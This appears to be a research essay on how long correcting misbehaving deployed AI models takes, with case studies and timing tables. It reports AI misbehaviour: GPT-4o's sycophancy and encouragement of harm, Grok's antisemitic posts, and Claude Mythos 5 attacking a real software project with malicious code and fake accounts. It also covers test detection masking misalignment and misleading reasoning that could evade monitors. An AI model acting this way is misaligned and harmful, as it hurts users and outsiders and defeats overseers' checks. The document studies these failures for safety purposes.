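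Zhang and colleagues kept the numbers of harmful and safety examples fixed across their five rounds, so their experiment shows that the results got worse but not how much extra training would have made up for it. That amount would be the most useful number for a developer. To learn whether repair still takes little training after repeated damage, researchers would have to find, in each round, the fewest harmful examples that break the model and the fewest safety examples that restore it.

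## How long correction takes in deployed systems

Correcting a deployed model takes more than retraining. It has six stages:

- *noticing* that the model misbehaves
- *diagnosing* the cause
- *deciding* what to do
- *fixing* the model, by retraining it or going back to a saved version
- *checking* the result
- *redeploying*, or replacing the faulty version everywhere it runs.

If the stages follow one another, the correction time is their sum. A company can also skip a stage or do two at once.

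### When faster retraining helps

The table gives invented times for two companies. In the first, people do most of the work. In the second, software does.

| Stage | Mostly people | Mostly software |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3 days | 1 hour |
| Diagnose | 2 days | 1 hour |
| Decide | 1 day | 30 minutes |
| Retrain | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Check | 2 days | 2 hours |
| Redeploy | 1 day | 30 minutes |
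| Total | 9 days 10 minutes | 5 hours 10 minutes |
| Total if retraining took 10 hours | 9 days 10 hours | 15 hours |

Cutting the retraining from ten hours to ten minutes shortens the first company's correction by 4% and the second company's by 66%. Ten minutes is a cautious figure, since the one-example repair of Llama-2 took little more than a minute of GPU time. Even faster retraining would barely shorten the first company's correction, and noticing the fault a day earlier would shorten it more. Cursor can release a new version every five hours, so it is probably closer to the second company, at least for faults that its automatic monitoring detects.

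Quick retraining can still help the first company a lot. If the company would otherwise have to repeat three weeks of safety training, a ten-minute repair cuts the total correction time from 30 days to nine.

Quick retraining saves little time even when repairs fail, because each new attempt also needs another check, and the checks account for most of the added time. With five attempts, the first company takes 17 days if retraining is quick and 19 days if it takes ten hours. A faulty repair can also pass its check if the bad behaviour depends on a cue that the testers don't know. The company then has to notice the fault again.

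### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies' accounts of their own failures give some real figures for how long correction took. They are fairly good evidence of dates and of warnings that staff missed, but weaker evidence of causes, because outsiders can't rerun the training. They also cover only faults that someone noticed and chose to publish, and leaving out the undiscovered ones probably makes detection look faster than it is.

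In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who posed as someone with an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. The new training had changed how the model treated people without removing its refusals, and OpenAI came to regard this as a safety problem.

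| Stage | What OpenAI did | Date in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Rolled out the update | 24 to 25 April |
| Notice | Watched usage and user feedback until the fault was clear | By Sunday 27 April |
| First fix | Changed the system prompt | Late on 27 April |
| Roll back and redeploy | Returned users to the previous version | From 28 April, about 24 hours |
| Diagnose | Published an early assessment of the causes | 2 May |

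The correction was complete about five days after the release began. The prompt change, which OpenAI expected to remove much of the harm, came after about three and a half days. OpenAI doesn't say when the first complaints arrived, but it says its staff monitored user feedback and other signals that weekend. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a fault lasting a few days could reach a very large number of people.

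None of the five days was spent on retraining. A one-minute repair would not have revealed the fault sooner, and the repaired model would still have needed a careful rollout. OpenAI attributes the 24 hours to keeping the service stable and avoiding new problems.

Before the release, some expert testers had also told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, yet no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the new version because of the users' positive reaction, and later called this the wrong decision. It could have avoided all five days by better weighing the evidence it already had.

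The diagnosis was harder because the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One change rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI's account includes no experiment that removes the changes one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

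### Grok in July 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had the shortest delay in these cases. Its chatbot Grok, which answers users on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on 8 July 2025. According to xAI's timeline, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to the code around the chatbot went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and stayed active for 16 hours, until the company temporarily disabled the bot.

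Those 16 hours include noticing the problem, deciding what to do and acting, and xAI doesn't give a separate time for each. Switching a model off is quicker than any repair, but it leaves users without service.

The fault was harder to explain than to stop. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. On 12 July, Maginative reports, he blamed the underlying model and wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt. The company investigated and found that the update had brought back old instructions for handling users' posts. In a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), it said the cause was independent of the language model.

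If the company is right, retraining would have been the wrong fix, even if it had been easy. Musk may have meant a broader problem with Grok's political tone, but outsiders can't tell whether he did.

An earlier fault in Grok was much easier to diagnose. In February 2025 users found an instruction in its public system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), an xAI engineer said the company removed the instruction as soon as people pointed it out. Anyone could identify this fault by reading the prompt, which isn't possible when the fault comes from a change in a model's weights.

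### Rolling back or retraining

OpenAI could roll back the model before it understood the fault because it had kept the previous version. A rollback requires only a saved version that people have reason to trust, and that version's record with real users is better evidence of its reliability than a new test. In the hypothetical company where people do most of the work, a rollback would take five days if it needed no diagnosis, retraining or further checks. Repairing the model would take nine days, even if retraining took ten minutes.

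A rollback removes everything the update added. OpenAI's rollback removed the flattery, but also the intended improvements to memory and newer data. A company that has spent weeks teaching a model a specialised task may lose enough to justify a slower repair. It can also use both methods, restoring the old version at once and repairing the new one while nobody is using it.

A rollback doesn't correct the training that caused the fault. If OpenAI had trained the next update with the same mix of rewards, that update could have behaved the same way, so OpenAI also planned changes to its training and system prompts. Developers still have to diagnose the fault after a rollback, but users don't have to use the faulty model in the meantime.

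A rollback, like any repair, doesn't change copies of open weights that other people have downloaded, as Roetzer points out in Marketing AI Institute's commentary on the GPT-4o case.

There may also be no good version to return to. If a fault has been present for several versions before anyone notices, a rollback either brings back an earlier form of the fault or discards months of improvements.

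### Faults that took months to find

Anyone who chatted with GPT-4o could see its sycophancy, but some faults appear only during long tasks whose transcripts few people read in full. In a *capture-the-flag* test, for example, a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. In four such tests, Claude models got into real outside systems because a configuration error had given them internet access.

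Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, which the company disclosed on 30 July 2026. The scan missed some transcripts, which staff found only in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts included a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for at least six months.

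Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Software can evidently check a huge number of transcripts once people know what sign to look for, but these searches began only after people knew the sign.

Safeguards around a model can fail unnoticed too. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that affected its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

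The UK's AI Security Institute noticed a similar problem sooner. In a capture-the-flag test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some safeguards, so this was not ordinary use. The unsanctioned activity, across this and other runs, lasted from 25 to 28 July, according to the institute's technical report as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The institute knows of no real-world harm that resulted.

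According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed on 28 July that unusual data was leaving its systems. Stopping the activity therefore didn't depend on understanding the model. On 23 October, 87 days later, the institute published its study of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way.

### Whether newer versions had improved

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which a model could attack an outsider unconnected to the task. They measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and read the models' written reasoning to see why they held back in other runs.

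| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
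| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, the rate fell from 60% to 0.3%. If that reflects a real change in behaviour, one new version corrected nearly the whole fault. But the newer Claude models' output also raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5's, which did so in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it detects a test may behave differently in deployment, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from test detection. Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

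Another reason to doubt the zero for GPT-5.5 is that the model mostly held back because an attack looked too difficult, so it might attack if the task were easier. The result for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs the model concluded that the results of its actions were fabricated.

Asking a model what it would do is much quicker than running whole tasks, but it proved an unreliable check. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in simulation and edited the notes from which Mythos 5 resumed its work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With 16 such edits, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, yet it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A developer who checked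 a repair by questioning the model could therefore approve one that fails when the model carries out the task.

Mythos 5's reasoning could also mislead a monitor. The model often justified the attack by arguing that the maintainer was simulated, though its evidence didn't support this. In the earlier incident at Anthropic involving the same model, such reasoning would probably have kept the company's monitor from flagging the behaviour.

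### How hard it is to confirm that misalignment is low

The broadest check is for any serious misalignment in a model, including kinds nobody has seen yet. Anthropic attempts this in its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models from February to July 2026. It rates the risk from misalignment as low, one step up from "very low" in its previous report. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find than it expects. Both problems also affect checks of repaired models.

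Two months later, METR staff reviewed this assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

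A low rating on these grounds is poor evidence that anyone has corrected a model's values. The rating could also stop being valid as models become more capable, even if their values stay the same.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had extensive non-public data for a later review of a different risk, that AI might speed up AI research. Even so, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is only tentative on one point, finding it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published that finding on 5 November, 16 weeks later.
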